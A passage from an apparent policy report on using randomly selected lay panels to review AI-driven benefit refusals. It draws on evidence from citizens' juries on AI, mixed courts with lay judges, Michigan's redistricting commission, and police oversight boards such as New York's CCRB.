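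*Odds Law* (2026) offers a way to express this as a number of effective voters. If γ is the correlation between any two members' chances of being right, the votes of *n* members vary about as much as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. In the example γ is 0.125, so 11 members are worth about five, and no panel of any size is worth more than eight. The formula measures only how much the votes scatter, so it cannot tell us by itself how often the majority is right.

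Members can also mislead each other. Suppose one assertive member speaks first and the others sometimes copy that member's vote. If the first speaker is wrong, each of the others is right only if they don't copy and also judge correctly. Members who would be right 60% of the time alone would then be right less than half the time if they copied more than one time in six. Having everyone write down a private view before the discussion would protect against this, and unlike an opening show of hands, it would not commit anybody in public.

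Complete independence is not a sensible goal, however. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. If panel members never talked and each saw a different part of the file, they would make varied mistakes, but many of them. Explaining the benefit rules to everyone makes members more competent, but also gives them a common source of error if the explanation is wrong. The practical remedy is to vary the sources: an advocate who attacks the decision, a claimant who speaks for herself, and documents the system never processed. Drawing members from different walks of life may help too, but not much if they have all read the same persuasive AI-generated explanation.

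### Lay people given AI cases

Citizens' juries have considered AI systems directly, though despite their name they recommend policies and do not decide individual cases. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people each met in Manchester and Coventry to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. The organisers recruited people mainly through a job website, balanced each group and paid every juror £500 for five days (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The jurors heard from a neutral expert on the trade-off, a lawyer, and one advocate for each side.

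They then considered four uses of AI. For each, they could choose a system with 75% accuracy and full explanations, one with 85% accuracy and partial explanations, or one with 95% accuracy and no explanations.

| Scenario | 75%, full explanation | 85%, partial explanation | 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
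| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave sensible reasons for choosing different systems in different cases. A stroke patient needs a quick and correct diagnosis, and one juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve. Several jurors doubted whether a computer could judge something as abstract as an offender's likelihood of reoffending, or distrusted the data behind the judgement. The Manchester and Coventry juries mostly voted alike, except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors divided equally among the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one.

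The jurors could not find out whether the trade-off between accuracy and explainability was real, because the organisers supplied the accuracy figures. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the UK data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, acknowledges that the trade-off may be false, since people can find ways to explain some highly accurate systems. It adds that the organisers arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. The witnesses may also have tilted the results. A kidney patient and a stroke charity worker spoke about the medical systems, whereas the witnesses for the other two scenarios were people who would use the systems rather than be subject to them.

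These votes pose a difficulty for lay review. The public may prefer medical AI that is accurate but unexplained, but without an explanation, a patient who wants to challenge a priority score has little to show a panel. Reviewers could check the test results that went into the score, but not much else.

The Royal Society of Arts (RSA) ran an earlier jury in 2018, with funding from the AI company DeepMind, on when it is appropriate to use automated decision systems at all. Between 25 and 29 people met over four days and heard 24 expert witnesses. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, the jurors wanted independent outside audits, a legal requirement to explain decisions and a right to appeal.

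The jurors were good at identifying the right technical questions. They asked how developers choose the training data, whether anyone updates it, how a system can make accurate predictions about a community missing from the data, and what happens if the system learns something its makers did not intend. Discussion among 29 people could not answer these questions, so the jurors could only list them as things somebody ought to establish.

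The jury also showed that people can judge a machine by their trust in the institution using it instead of by evidence about the machine. Jurors broadly supported AI in the National Health Service, which the RSA attributes partly to their high trust in the service. They were much more worried about facial recognition by the police, whom they trusted less. Evidence supported that worry, since more than 90% of the matches made by the systems on trial at the time were wrong. But a trusted hospital can also buy a bad system, and a panel that judged individual scores by the hospital's reputation would fail the patients who most needed its review.

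The RSA reports that jurors understood much faster when experts used practical examples and analogies, such as comparing an algorithm to a recipe. Some jurors, particularly older people, struggled with the idea that a machine can learn without someone programming each step. These are the organisers' impressions, since nobody tested the jurors' understanding before and after.

In the most recent of the three, in Brussels, residents discussed how a hypothetical AI system might share out electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped to run the process, report in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* that the organisers selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers. Fourteen came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. A panel with 11 seats could not work if it lost members at that rate, which is another reason for compulsory service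 or a supply of substitutes.

The jurors ranked values and kinds of household, and agreed that the system should meet everyone's basic needs, favour disadvantaged people and take account of users' objections. They repeatedly asked what data it would use and how it would reach its decisions, but the researchers had no definite answers. The researchers also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. One juror complained afterwards that the process was biased because it allowed no such debate. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that the resulting list of principles looked much like the abstract lists that experts produce.

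A benefits panel would have two advantages over the Brussels jury. The system would exist, so somebody could test it, and the members would have a particular file to read. The panel would share the third limitation, because whether the agency should use AI is outside its remit. Unlike the jury, a review panel has a good reason for this limit, and the office should tell members about it on the first morning.

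### What members can judge and what needs a test

None of these juries had to decide whether an AI system had been right about one person. Together with the trial evidence, they suggest that lay members can weigh documents and testimony, notice gaps and ask pertinent questions, but cannot find out how a system behaves by discussing it. Many of the questions in a hearing require both weighing evidence and finding out how the system behaves.

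| Question in the disability case | What the members can do | What a technician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Can she really not sit for more than twenty minutes? | Read the letter, listen to her and decide whom to believe | Nothing |
| Did the missing letter affect the score? | Decide what should follow if it did | Run the claim again with the letter included |
| Is the system's stated reason the real one? | Notice if it contradicts the file | Change the fact it cites and see whether the score moves |
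| Is the system reliable for people with spinal injuries? | Ask for the error rate and refuse to accept a general one | Check a large sample of similar claims |

The third question is the easiest to get wrong, because an AI system can give a fluent reason that fits the documents but had no influence on the score. Eleven careful readers would not notice the problem. Until somebody has tested the reason, members should treat it as the defender's argument and feel free to challenge it.

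Tests take time, so a panel that meets on Monday and votes on Wednesday cannot order many of them. The panel's office could run the common ones before each hearing and keep a technician on call to answer members' questions in public, with both advocates present. The technician would need to be independent of the agency and would have considerable influence over the members, a familiar problem in mixed courts, where lay judges sit beside professionals. If the agency or its supplier refuses a test, the members do not have to guess the result, because the agency has the burden of proof and may be unable to meet it without the test.

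## Do lay members hold their own beside experts? The evidence from mixed courts

A technician who explains a benefits system to a lay panel knows far more about it than the members do, and they can't easily check the explanation. Lay judges in mixed courts face the same kind of imbalance, and their votes usually count as much as the professional judge's. The comparison is a little unfair to lay panels, because their advisers would not vote or join the deliberation. Still, mixed courts offer the best evidence on how far ordinary people defer to a colleague who knows more.

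### Who can outvote whom

| Court | Professionals | Lay members | Votes needed | Can the lay members prevail alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, lower criminal court | 1 | 2 | Two-thirds to convict | Yes, if both agree |
| Germany, some administrative courts | 3 | 2 | Simple majority | No |
| Sweden, serious criminal cases | 1 | 3 | Simple majority | Yes, if all three agree |
| Japan, serious criminal cases | 3 | 6 | Majority that includes a professional | No |
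| Córdoba, Argentina, gravest crimes | 3, one of whom votes only to break a tie | 8 | Simple majority | Yes, if six agree |
| South Korea, advisory jury | The judge decides | The jury advises | None binds the judge | No |

Machura (2016), in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, considers it proven that lay judges have the most influence when they clearly outnumber the professionals. When lay judges are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can settle the case among themselves. German criminal courts limit this by requiring a two-thirds majority to convict, so three professionals cannot convict if two lay judges hold out against them.

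Japan introduced its mixed courts in 2009, after wrongful convictions in death penalty cases and years of conviction rates near 100%. Hans and colleagues report that the rate has stayed at 98% or above since then. Prosecutors may bring only strong cases, so the rate does not show that the lay members are powerless. But even when all six citizens agree, they still need the support of at least one professional judge. A lay panel reviewing AI decisions under a similar rule would be less likely to misread the law, but a deployer would know to focus on winning over the professionals.

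South Korea went further in 2008 and made its jury purely advisory, partly because its constitution guarantees trial by a judge and partly because of doubts about jurors' competence. After five years of monitoring, a review committee judged the juries favourably and recommended that courts normally accept their verdicts. The Supreme Court has also supported deference to juries, but their verdicts remain advisory. On the six-level scale of democratic power, the committee wanted to move the jury from roughly L1 to L2. A government that starts a lay panel as an advisory pilot, intending to strengthen it later, may likewise find that good results are not enough to change the panel's powers.

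### What German judges and lay judges report

*Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (Casper and Zeisel, 1972) surveyed presiding judges about their lay colleagues, much as Kalven and Zeisel had surveyed American judges about juries. According to Hans and colleagues, the study indicated that lay judges rarely influenced verdicts on guilt but had some influence on sentences. Casper nevertheless concluded that lay judges "exercise independent judgment". Both can be true, because people who think independently often agree about easy cases. Police, prosecutors and judges filter German cases before trial, and many defendants plead guilty. Lay judges also tend to be well-educated, middle-class and in their fifties and sixties, with views close to those of the professionals.

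Lay members fare less well in contested cases. Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, examines courts where two lay judges sit with one professional and can outvote the professional on any decision. Anecdotal evidence suggests that they have almost no chance of doing so unless they agree with each other from the start. A professional in the minority can often persuade one of the lay judges, while a lay judge in the minority is more likely to give way.

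Lay judges report more influence. Machura surveyed 568 of them in the criminal courts of Bochum and Frankfurt in the late 1990s, and another 301 in 2000 in administrative courts, where citizens challenge public authorities. More than 70% of those in criminal courts and about half of those in administrative courts thought that at least some cases during their service would have ended differently without lay members, though this could mean two cases in five years. In a smaller study by Glöckner and Landsberg, lay judges would have preferred a different decision from the professionals' in 4% to 5% of cases.

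Counting votes cannot settle whether lay judges hold their own in German courts, because deliberations are secret and the courts seldom take a formal vote. The judges talk until everyone seems to agree, and many later believe that the result was what they had in mind all along. A professional may forget that a lay colleague's question changed the discussion, and a lay judge may misremember a polite nod as a sign of having persuaded someone. Surveys of either group include these errors.

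In Machura's administrative court data, lay judges who had read at least part of the case file more often got a dissenting opinion accepted, as did those who said the presiding judge gave them enough opportunity to speak. Years of service made no difference. Reading the file may not be the cause, since keen people may both read files and argue well, but it is easy to encourage. In the criminal courts, usually only the professional judge has read the file, which makes it hard for lay judges even to ask a good question. Members of an AI review panel would have the same difficulty if only the deployer's engineer had seen the system's logs.

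Professionals can also appeal to the usual practice of the courts, which only they know, or warn that a higher court will see the case differently. One lay judge told Machura that the professional "is often asked how similar cases have been decided" and can steer the decision by answering. The permanent staff of a lay panel would have this kind of knowledge too, because they would hear hundreds of cases while each member hears twelve.

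An outvoted professional judge can also undermine the verdict afterwards, because the professional writes the judgment. Rennig warns that the written reasons can be used this way. Machura describes the crudest version, in which the judge puts obvious mistakes into the text so that an appeal court will overturn the verdict. Nobody knows how often this happens. One proposed safeguard is to have the lay judges sign the final text. A lay panel's clerk would have the same opportunity, so the members should approve the written reasons before they leave on Friday.

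### Published votes in Córdoba

Córdoba is a better comparison for a standing panel in two respects. The province draws the names of its lay members from the voter rolls, and they normally serve in only one trial. It also publishes how each member voted. Bergoglio (2016), in *Citizen Views on Punishment*, analysed 360 decisions from 2005 to 2012, most of them in homicide cases.

| Who made up the majority | Decisions | Share |
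|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 284 | 79% |
| The professionals and at least four lay members | 50 | 14% |
| One professional and at least five lay members | 16 | 4% |
| Lay members only | 2 | 0.6% |
| Not recorded | 8 | 2% |

Lay members outnumbered the voting professionals by four to one and outvoted them twice in eight years, once to acquit and once to convict. American juries, which deliberate without a judge, disagreed with the judge's preferred verdict in roughly a quarter of trials. The countries and cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is so large that deliberating with judges probably accounts for some of it.

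Lay members dissented, but rarely. In 48 decisions, a group made up only of lay members opposed both voting judges, and in 32 of those the lay group was more lenient. *Governance in Córdoba's Mixed Tribunal* (Amietta, 2011) reports that in the first four years only 39 lay votes, or 3.5%, went against both judges.

Published votes show what people decided but not how they reached their decisions. In a survey of 715 former jurors commissioned by the province's highest court, 84% said they had been able to present their own views. Most of the jurors Bergoglio's team interviewed felt respected, but two said the judges had pressed them to change their minds. Amietta describes gentler methods, such as teaching jurors how to judge, correcting them when they stray, and treating them with a courtesy that makes disagreement feel rude. Judges also let jurors see the prosecution's file, although the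 law forbids it. Access to documents helped German lay judges to dissent, but a file compiled by one side can discourage dissent. The same would probably happen to a panel that received only the deployer's account of its AI system.

Deference seems to come from the jurors as well as from the judges. *Making legal sense* (2025), based on interviews with 33 former jurors, quotes a bakery owner who felt "like a pupil" beside people who had studied so much. It also describes jurors who took up the law's standards and expected the professionals to keep to them. One thought an acquittal was right because the evidence left doubts, though it still bothered him that nobody knew who had committed the crime. A benefits panel needs members who respect the rules in this way. The danger is that respect for a lawyer's knowledge of the rules could lead them to accept the lawyer's view of the facts.

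### Party nominees in Gothenburg

In Sweden, researchers can study lay judges' influence despite the secrecy of deliberations, because lay judges are assigned to cases more or less at random. If defendants who get a certain kind of lay judge are convicted more often, that lay judge is probably the reason. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, applied this reasoning to 956 cases of violent and other crimes against people at the Gothenburg District Court between 2009 and 2012. They checked that the lay judges' characteristics were largely unrelated to those of the defendants and the charges.

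Swedish lay judges are party nominees, not a random sample of the public. They put themselves forward, and the local council appoints them for four years in proportion to each party's share of its seats. In the Gothenburg cases, a lay judge from the far-right Sweden Democrats raised the share of charges that ended in conviction by 17 percentage points when the defendant had an Arabic-sounding name and by 16 points when the defendant was under 21. A lay judge from the Left Party, which has a strongly feminist programme, raised it by 14 points when there was a female victim.

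The figure for defendants with Arabic-sounding names rests on few people. The sample had 255 of them, and a Sweden Democrat sat on about 9% of cases, which suggests that only about 23 of these defendants had a Sweden Democrat on their panel. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though the effect is statistically significant and persisted through many changes to the analysis.

Lay judges also affected one another. Centrists, especially inexperienced ones, voted more like a Left Party or Sweden Democrat member when they sat with one. Anwar and colleagues used simulations to separate two explanations. Some members had changed their minds, which could change the verdict, while others had joined a majority that would have won anyway, to avoid a recorded dissent. At least a third of the Left Party members' influence on colleagues came from changing minds. Almost none of the Sweden Democrats'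 influence did, so they affected verdicts mainly through their own votes.

These results cast some doubt on the usual reading of the German and Argentine figures, because they show that lay judges can influence verdicts even when they rarely dissent. Fewer than 2% of Gothenburg's lay judges dissented from the verdict, yet changing one of the three lay judges on a panel could move conviction rates by 14 points or more in some kinds of case.

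This influence was unwelcome, largely because of party nomination. Parties reserve places for volunteers who share a programme, and those people then sit in case after case for years. A lottery would remove the nomination and the volunteering, but some of the people selected would still hold hostile views. If 4% of the public held a certain hostile view, about 36% of panels of 11 would include at least one person who held it. That person would have far less weight than a Swedish lay judge, who has one of four votes and serves for four years. Panel composition would still matter under random selection, since earlier studies of Florida juries by the same researchers found that verdicts varied with the race and age of the people who happened to be in the jury pool.

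### Michigan's redistricting commission

The clearest case of lay people deferring to experts comes from outside the courts. In Michigan, a commission drew unlawful electoral districts on its experts' advice.

The old commission of Democrats and Republicans deadlocked in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and never produced a map. The 2018 amendment replaced it with a commission chosen through three rounds of random draws among applicants, with seats for supporters of each main party and for people who supported neither. The amendment also disqualified political insiders, guaranteed the commission funding and its own lawyers, and required extensive public participation. Opponents said a body of "neophytes" could be neither democratic nor competent.

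Bagenstos considers the first round of maps a success overall. Most members were genuine outsiders, and the maps scored exceptionally well on fairness between the parties. He helped draft the amendment, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about what went wrong.

The 13 members had no experience of redistricting and no knowledge of election law, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Agee et al. v. Benson et al* (2023). They hired a voting-rights lawyer, Bruce Adelson, and a political scientist, Lisa Handley, and also had a general counsel, Julianne Pastula. The experts' band for the Black share of a district's voting-age population was 35% to 45%. Nearly 80% of Detroit's residents are Black, as Gander Newsroom reports, so staying within that band meant joining pieces of the city to whiter areas outside it. In one district the share fell to 19%.

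The three federal judges ruled unanimously in December 2023 and found no support in Supreme Court precedent for the claim that federal law required such percentages. They barred further elections in the 13 districts they found unlawful, seven for the state's House and six for its Senate (*Opinion and Order*, 2024).

The problem was that the commissioners had no one to challenge the experts' advice. Nothing in Bagenstos's account suggests that the experts were corrupt or favoured a party. The amendment had strict rules about partisans but none comparable for advisers. The commission hired a single outside voting-rights lawyer and treated the general counsel's job as enforcing that lawyer's advice. A commissioner who doubted the percentages would have had to overrule two lawyers on a point of law, with no legal training and no other lawyer to cite.

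Bagenstos proposes exposing members to advisers who really disagree and giving them the confidence to resolve the disagreement themselves, as elected legislators do. He does not think better technical training would have been enough. This is a plausible reading of one commission's experience, but nobody has yet tested it in another. It would also take more than adding a second expert. The commission already had one in Handley, and WKAR (2023) reports that Adelson presented his advice to the commission as a finding the two of them shared.

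### Whom should a panel ask about the system?

Members of an AI review panel would often need technical advice, which could come from the deployer's engineers, a neutral adviser or rival experts.

The engineers know the system best and may be the only people with access to its logs, but they are also defending their own work. Suppose a member in the disability case asks whether the system processed the consultant's letter, and the engineer replies that it takes in every document in the file. That could be true in the sense that the system stored an image of the letter, but it would mislead the panel if the system never turned the image into text. Only somebody who knows how such systems work would think to ask about that. The engineers should give evidence, but the panel should not rely on them alone.

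A neutral adviser employed by the panel's office avoids that conflict of interest. But Michigan's advisers worked for the commission too, and an honest adviser can still be wrong. The mixed courts also raise the worry that a permanent adviser would come to resemble a presiding judge, with the authority of knowing how things are usually done. Keeping the adviser out of the deliberation room would help, and so would a different kind of induction. German lay judges complain that their training covers how to avoid disqualification but little about their rights. A panel's office could use part of Monday to take its members through a past case in which the adviser was wrong.

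Rival experts, the remedy that follows most directly from Michigan, improve a panel's answers only when members can judge between them better than chance. In an example with invented figures, an adviser answers technical questions correctly 90% of the time and the panel always accepts the answer, so the panel is also right 90% of the time. If the panel instead hears two such experts whose mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 81% of cases, both are wrong in 1%, and they disagree in 18%. If members pick the right expert in 70% of the disagreements, the panel is right in about 94% of cases (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7). If they can only guess, it is right in 90%, the same as with one adviser.

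Even members who are guessing would gain something from hearing two advisers, because they could see from the disagreements which answers are unsafe to rely on. The panel could then accept the points on which the advisers agree and order a test on the rest. With only one adviser, members who are guessing can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

Two experts help the panel only if they give their honest opinions. If one always supports the agency and the other always supports the claimant, they will disagree in every case, and the panel is left with its own 70% accuracy, well below what it would have achieved with a single neutral adviser. The experts' mistakes also have to be reasonably independent. Two engineers who both learned about the system from the supplier's manual will both repeat the manual's errors.

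The panel's office could meet both conditions fairly well by choosing two experts by lot from a register, paying each a fixed fee, and asking for separate written answers before either knew what the other thought. Neither side would have hired them. The members would also need instructions for disagreements that remain after testing. They would have to ask whether the disputed point could have changed the result. In the disability case it plainly could have, since the claimant was three points short and nobody had assessed her most important document. An unresolved disagreement alone should not mean that the agency has failed to meet its burden of proof, because one contrarian on the register could then defeat every refusal.

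Hiring two experts for each of 12 cases a week would be expensive, but most technical questions are about the system rather than the claimant. For example, the answer to whether the system can read a scanned letter is the same in every case until the supplier updates the software. The office could put such questions to rival experts once, test the points they dispute, and give later panels the answers along with any dissents. It would need to keep showing panels the dissents, because a settled answer presented without them would have much the same force as the 35% to 45% rule had in Michigan.

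## Can the organisation under review weaken its reviewers? The evidence from police oversight boards

Careful members and good advisers will not help a panel if the deployer can withhold documents, ignore verdicts or get the panel abolished. Police oversight boards have faced all three problems in some form. The COPS Office, the branch of the US Justice Department that supports community policing, defines civilian oversight as independent, continuing review of a police agency by people outside it. Politicians usually appoint those people, though sometimes the police do. We can therefore learn from the boards about reviewers' powers and independence, but little about selection by lot.

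### Investigators, reviewers and auditors

American police oversight bodies come in three main types, according to *Models of Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement*, a guide from their national association, NACOLE. Investigation-focused boards have their own staff to interview witnesses and collect evidence. Review-focused boards read the file after the police have investigated themselves, and say whether they agree with the findings. Auditors and monitors look for patterns across many cases and recommend changes to policy or training. The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research group, reports that 35% of the 97 bodies in one set of research were investigation-focused.

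A review-focused board would have done little for the warehouse worker whose consultant's letter went unread. It would have received the agency's own account of her claim, and the agency would not have mentioned a letter it never noticed. The hypothetical panel is closer to an investigation-focused board because its office gathers the evidence.

### From complaint to penalty in New York

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) is the largest police oversight body in the United States, and it publishes enough figures to show where complaints drop out of the process. Of its 15 members, the mayor picks five, the city council five, the police commissioner three and the public advocate one, while the mayor and the council's speaker jointly choose the chair. More than 200 civilian employees do the daily work.

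The board received 5,621 complaints in 2025 (CCRB, 2026) and fully investigated about 2,000 of them (Kim and Max, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani taps veteran Black leader to head NYPD watchdog*). Some complaints are not fully investigated because the complainant withdraws, never gives a statement or is already suing. The board leaves others without a full investigation because it is short of money. In the 2025 fiscal year it closed 1,479 complaints, more than a quarter of those it received, without investigating them (New York City Comptroller, *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board’s Investigations*).

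When an investigation ends, three board members vote on each allegation, normally one chosen by the mayor, one by the council and one by the police commissioner. The commissioner's nominees hold a fifth of the board's seats but a third of the votes on a typical panel. If the members find that misconduct probably occurred, they "substantiate" the allegation and recommend a penalty, using the police department's own guidelines.

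A recommendation for retraining or the loss of up to ten vacation days goes to the department's lawyers and then to the commissioner. In more serious cases, the board's prosecutors usually bring charges at a disciplinary trial, but the judge is a police department official. The commissioner can change both the verdict and the penalty.

The board substantiated allegations in just over 960 complaints in 2025, the second-highest number in ten years (CCRB 2025). In the first half of 2026 it completed 905 full investigations and substantiated 392 of them, or 43%, according to CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026). Whether the commissioner then imposed the recommended penalty depended heavily on who held the office. CCRB's *Annual Report 2025* puts the concurrence rate, the share of cases in which the commissioner imposes at least the recommended penalty, at 30% in 2024 and 84% in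 2025.

### How the commissioners said no

The comptroller's audit suggests that the 2024 figure reflects the police department's refusal to look at late cases, rather than disagreement with its reviewers about most cases. New York law generally gives the city 18 months from the incident to start disciplinary proceedings. For about two years, until the end of February 2025, the department wanted at least 60 days of that period for its own review and refused to look at cases that arrived with less time left.

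The next table covers the less serious cases that the comptroller examined from January 2024 to May 2025. The last column is based on the comptroller's counts and excludes cases that the department closed without reading.

| Commissioner | Cases received | Closed without review | Recommended penalty imposed | Share of all cases | Share of cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Caban | 721 | 538 | 165 | 23% | 90% |
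| Thomas Donlon (acting) | 302 | 283 | 19 | 6% | 100% |
| Jessica Tisch | 906 | 172 | 705 | 78% | 96% |
| All three | 1,929 | 993 | 889 | 46% | 95% |

When the department read a case, it accepted the recommendation 95% of the time. Of the 1,040 recommendations it did not follow, it rejected or reduced only 47 after reading them. Late cases may have been harder or weaker than the others, so the department might not have accepted as many of those. Still, the commissioners' power to overrule the board mattered much less in these cases than their power to ignore it.

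The deadline was often further away than the department's policy implied, since 577 of the 993 unread cases had more than 30 working days left. But the board was slow too. In 62% of its substantiated cases, it took more than 480 days to finish, which left at most about two months before the deadline. Complaints had risen by 68% in four years, while the board's authorised staff grew by 21%. Finished investigations then waited an average of five months for a panel, partly because the politicians responsible for appointments had left seats empty. By the end of June 2026, 1,838 of the board's open cases, more than half, were waiting for members to review them.

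Tisch dropped the 60-day rule in March 2025, which explains most of the recovery in the concurrence rate. In 2025 the board substantiated allegations against 1,757 officers, and for 1,109 of them it finished within 60 days of the deadline. A commissioner who restored the rule could leave most of those officers undisciplined without disputing any of the board's findings.

In the most serious cases, too, a high concurrence rate can hide how much control the police have. CCRB's *Administrative Prosecution Unit Report 2026 Q2* (2026) gives a rate of 89% for the second quarter of 2026. That quarter had 74 plea deals and only seven trial verdicts, so the rate mostly reflects penalties that officers had already agreed to. In many deals, the officer gave up ten vacation days or fewer, although the board's guidelines now reserve charges for misconduct that carries a penalty of at least 11. At the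 seven trials, the police department's judges cleared four officers completely. They found another guilty on one of two charges and recommended training, although the board's prosecutors had asked for the officer to be dismissed. The commissioner approved the verdicts, and the board had no further say.

The commissioner's veto still matters in the cases that the public notices most. In 2019 Lieutenant Jonathan Rivera shot and killed Allan Feliz during a traffic stop. French (2026), in *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight*, recounts that the department kept the case for two years, until after the ordinary deadline had passed. The board's lawyers then had to prove that Rivera had broken state law, because a breach of police rules was no longer enough. A police department judge ruled in their favour and recommended dismissal. Commissioner Tisch overturned the verdict, citing the state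 attorney general's decision not to prosecute.

An officer can also leave before the trial. The board brought charges over the fatal shooting of Win Rozario, a 19-year-old in a mental health crisis, but one of the two officers filed for retirement in August 2025 and the department did not tell the board. Warren (2026) reports in *Mayor Mamdani orders review of NYPD use of force policies* that the department has since set up a notification system meant to let proceedings finish before an officer retires. An AI deployer could unintentionally cause a similar problem. If it updates its system every month, the version that refused a benefit in March may no longer exist when the panel hears the appeal in September.

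### Who holds the video

Body-worn cameras changed the board's work more than any reform of its powers did. In the ten years before the police widely used them, the board closed 52% of cases because it could not determine the facts, according to Newsday. By 2024 this had fallen to 22%. In June 2026 the board substantiated allegations in 40% of the investigations that had video and in none of those without it. There were probably few investigations without video, since the board obtained body-camera footage in 93% of its full investigations in 2025.

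But the police hold the footage, and the board has to request it. The department has agreed to supply unredacted video within ten days. The City of New York reports that the average response time was 14 days in the first four months of the 2026 fiscal year, up from six days in the same period a year earlier. Long waits matter more than the average, and 26 of the 137 requests outstanding at the end of June 2026 had been waiting for at least 90 days. French reports that after the police killed Kawaski Trawick, the board waited 18 months for the footage, and that the delay limited which charges it could bring.

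The city council passed a bill to give investigators automatic access. Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on his last day in office, in December 2025. The council overrode many of his other late vetoes but not that one, which French attributes partly to new council members who reportedly did not understand how important the bill was.

The department did not cause every delay. The comptroller calculated that the board took 185 days on average to request and collect all its evidence, while the police answered requests in 30 days on average. The board objected that the 185 days include employment records, which it deliberately requests last. Direct access would have removed the wait and the dispute over who caused it.

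An AI system's logs are the nearest equivalent to the video. They can record which documents the system read, which version was running and what score it produced. The warehouse worker's advocate could use them to show in minutes that the system had skipped the letter, so the panel would not have to rely only on the worker's word and the agency's.

### Pressure on members and on the law

The people who appoint a board can also weaken it. Adams reportedly asked Arva Rice, the interim chair, to resign after she criticised the wait for the Trawick footage. The next interim chair, Mohammad Khalid, resigned after a police union campaign and wrote that the union's spokesperson had "pushed me to the brink". Adams then chose Pat Smith, a board member who had called for perjury charges against people whose complaints the board dismisses. Board panels have historically disagreed with their investigators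 about 10% of the time. Two 2025 panels that included Smith disagreed with them 48% and 40% of the time.

The largest police union, the PBA, makes the opposite accusation, that the board's members are anti-police activists. It cites the fact that they overturned only 486 of investigators' 10,279 recommendations in 2025, or about 5%. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the union counts recommendations of every kind, while the figures for Smith's panels cover only allegations that investigators had wanted to substantiate. Members would also be expected to agree with investigators at a high rate if the investigators were usually right.

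A lottery would prevent both sides from capturing the board through appointments. But the staff would still be appointed, and the union attacks the board's investigators as well as its members, so a standing panel's staff would need protection against dismissal for unwelcome findings. New York's board had no permanent chair from 2022 until 31 July 2026, when the New York City Mayor's Office announced one in *Mayor Mamdani Appoints Jennifer Jones Austin as CCRB Chair* (2026). In the meantime, the mayor alone chose interim chairs, who decided which panel heard which case.

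During his campaign, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supported giving the board the final word on discipline, but he later backed away from the idea. French cites a newspaper report that Tisch would stay on as commissioner only if she kept that power.

In Florida, opponents of oversight went to the state legislature. A law signed in April 2024 bars local governments from passing or enforcing rules on civilian oversight of misconduct investigations, according to Plural Policy's summary, *HB 601* (2024). Sheriffs and police chiefs may set up boards to review policies and procedures. According to the Florida Senate, each board has three to seven members, one of whom must be a retired officer, and the sheriff or chief appoints them all.

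Police unions backed the law as a protection for officers' rights (Sabino, *Police Oversight in Florida Is Already Weak*, 2024). Governor Ron DeSantis called the existing boards "stacked with activists" (Local 10 News, *Concerns raised after new Florida law limits citizen police oversight*, 2024). The ACLU of Florida argued that the press had exaggerated, because nothing in the law dissolved existing panels (*Effect of House Bill 601 on the Activities of Existing Citizen-Review Panels*, 2024). At least 15 boards nevertheless closed or suspended their work (WLRN, *Civilian police oversight in Florida crumbles after new law kicks in*, 2025).

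A city that created an AI review panel by local ordinance would run the same risk. A software supplier with contracts across a state would find it cheaper to lobby one legislature than to fight dozens of panels. A panel created by the state or national legislature would be safer, and one established in a constitution would be safer still.

### Does oversight change what the police do?

The evidence on whether police departments can weaken their oversight boards is thin. A US Bureau of Justice Statistics comparison of large city police departments, using 2002 data, found about 12 force complaints per 100 officers where a civilian review board existed and about seven elsewhere. Departments with a board upheld 6% of these complaints, compared with 11% in the others. The boards may not have caused these differences, because cities often create a board after a scandal, and people may complain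 more readily, and about weaker cases, when an outside body is involved. Data from a single year cannot separate these explanations from an effect on police conduct.

*Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement* (De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner, 2016) combines a review of research with data from 97 oversight executives. Such executives can describe their budgets and powers well, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their oversight makes officers behave better.

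New York allows a crude before-and-after comparison. In the less serious cases, the concurrence rate rose from 26% in 2024 to 86% in 2025, so officers faced a much higher chance of punishment. Complaints fell by less than 1% in 2025 and rose by 2% in the first half of 2026, compared with the same period of 2025. If stronger discipline deterred misconduct, the effect was too small or too slow to show in the number of complaints. But complaints are a poor measure of misconduct, because people may complain more once they expect complaints to be acted on, and the police stepped up enforcement of minor offences in the same period.

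A better study would follow many cities before and after they changed a board's powers, alongside similar cities that changed nothing, and would measure something other than complaints, such as injuries. A benefits agency could run a cleaner test by introducing review panels in half of its regional offices, chosen at random, and having independent assessors check a sample of refusals from every office. If panels made the agency more careful, wrong refusals would fall in the offices with panels, even among people who never appealed.

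### Two bodies closer to the proposal

A statutory code under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 requires police forces in England and Wales to arrange for community representatives to scrutinise their stop-and-search records. Many forces do this through panels of volunteers, who read the officer's stated grounds for individual searches and often watch the video. Members don't need legal training to recognise that "he looked nervous" is a poor reason to search someone.

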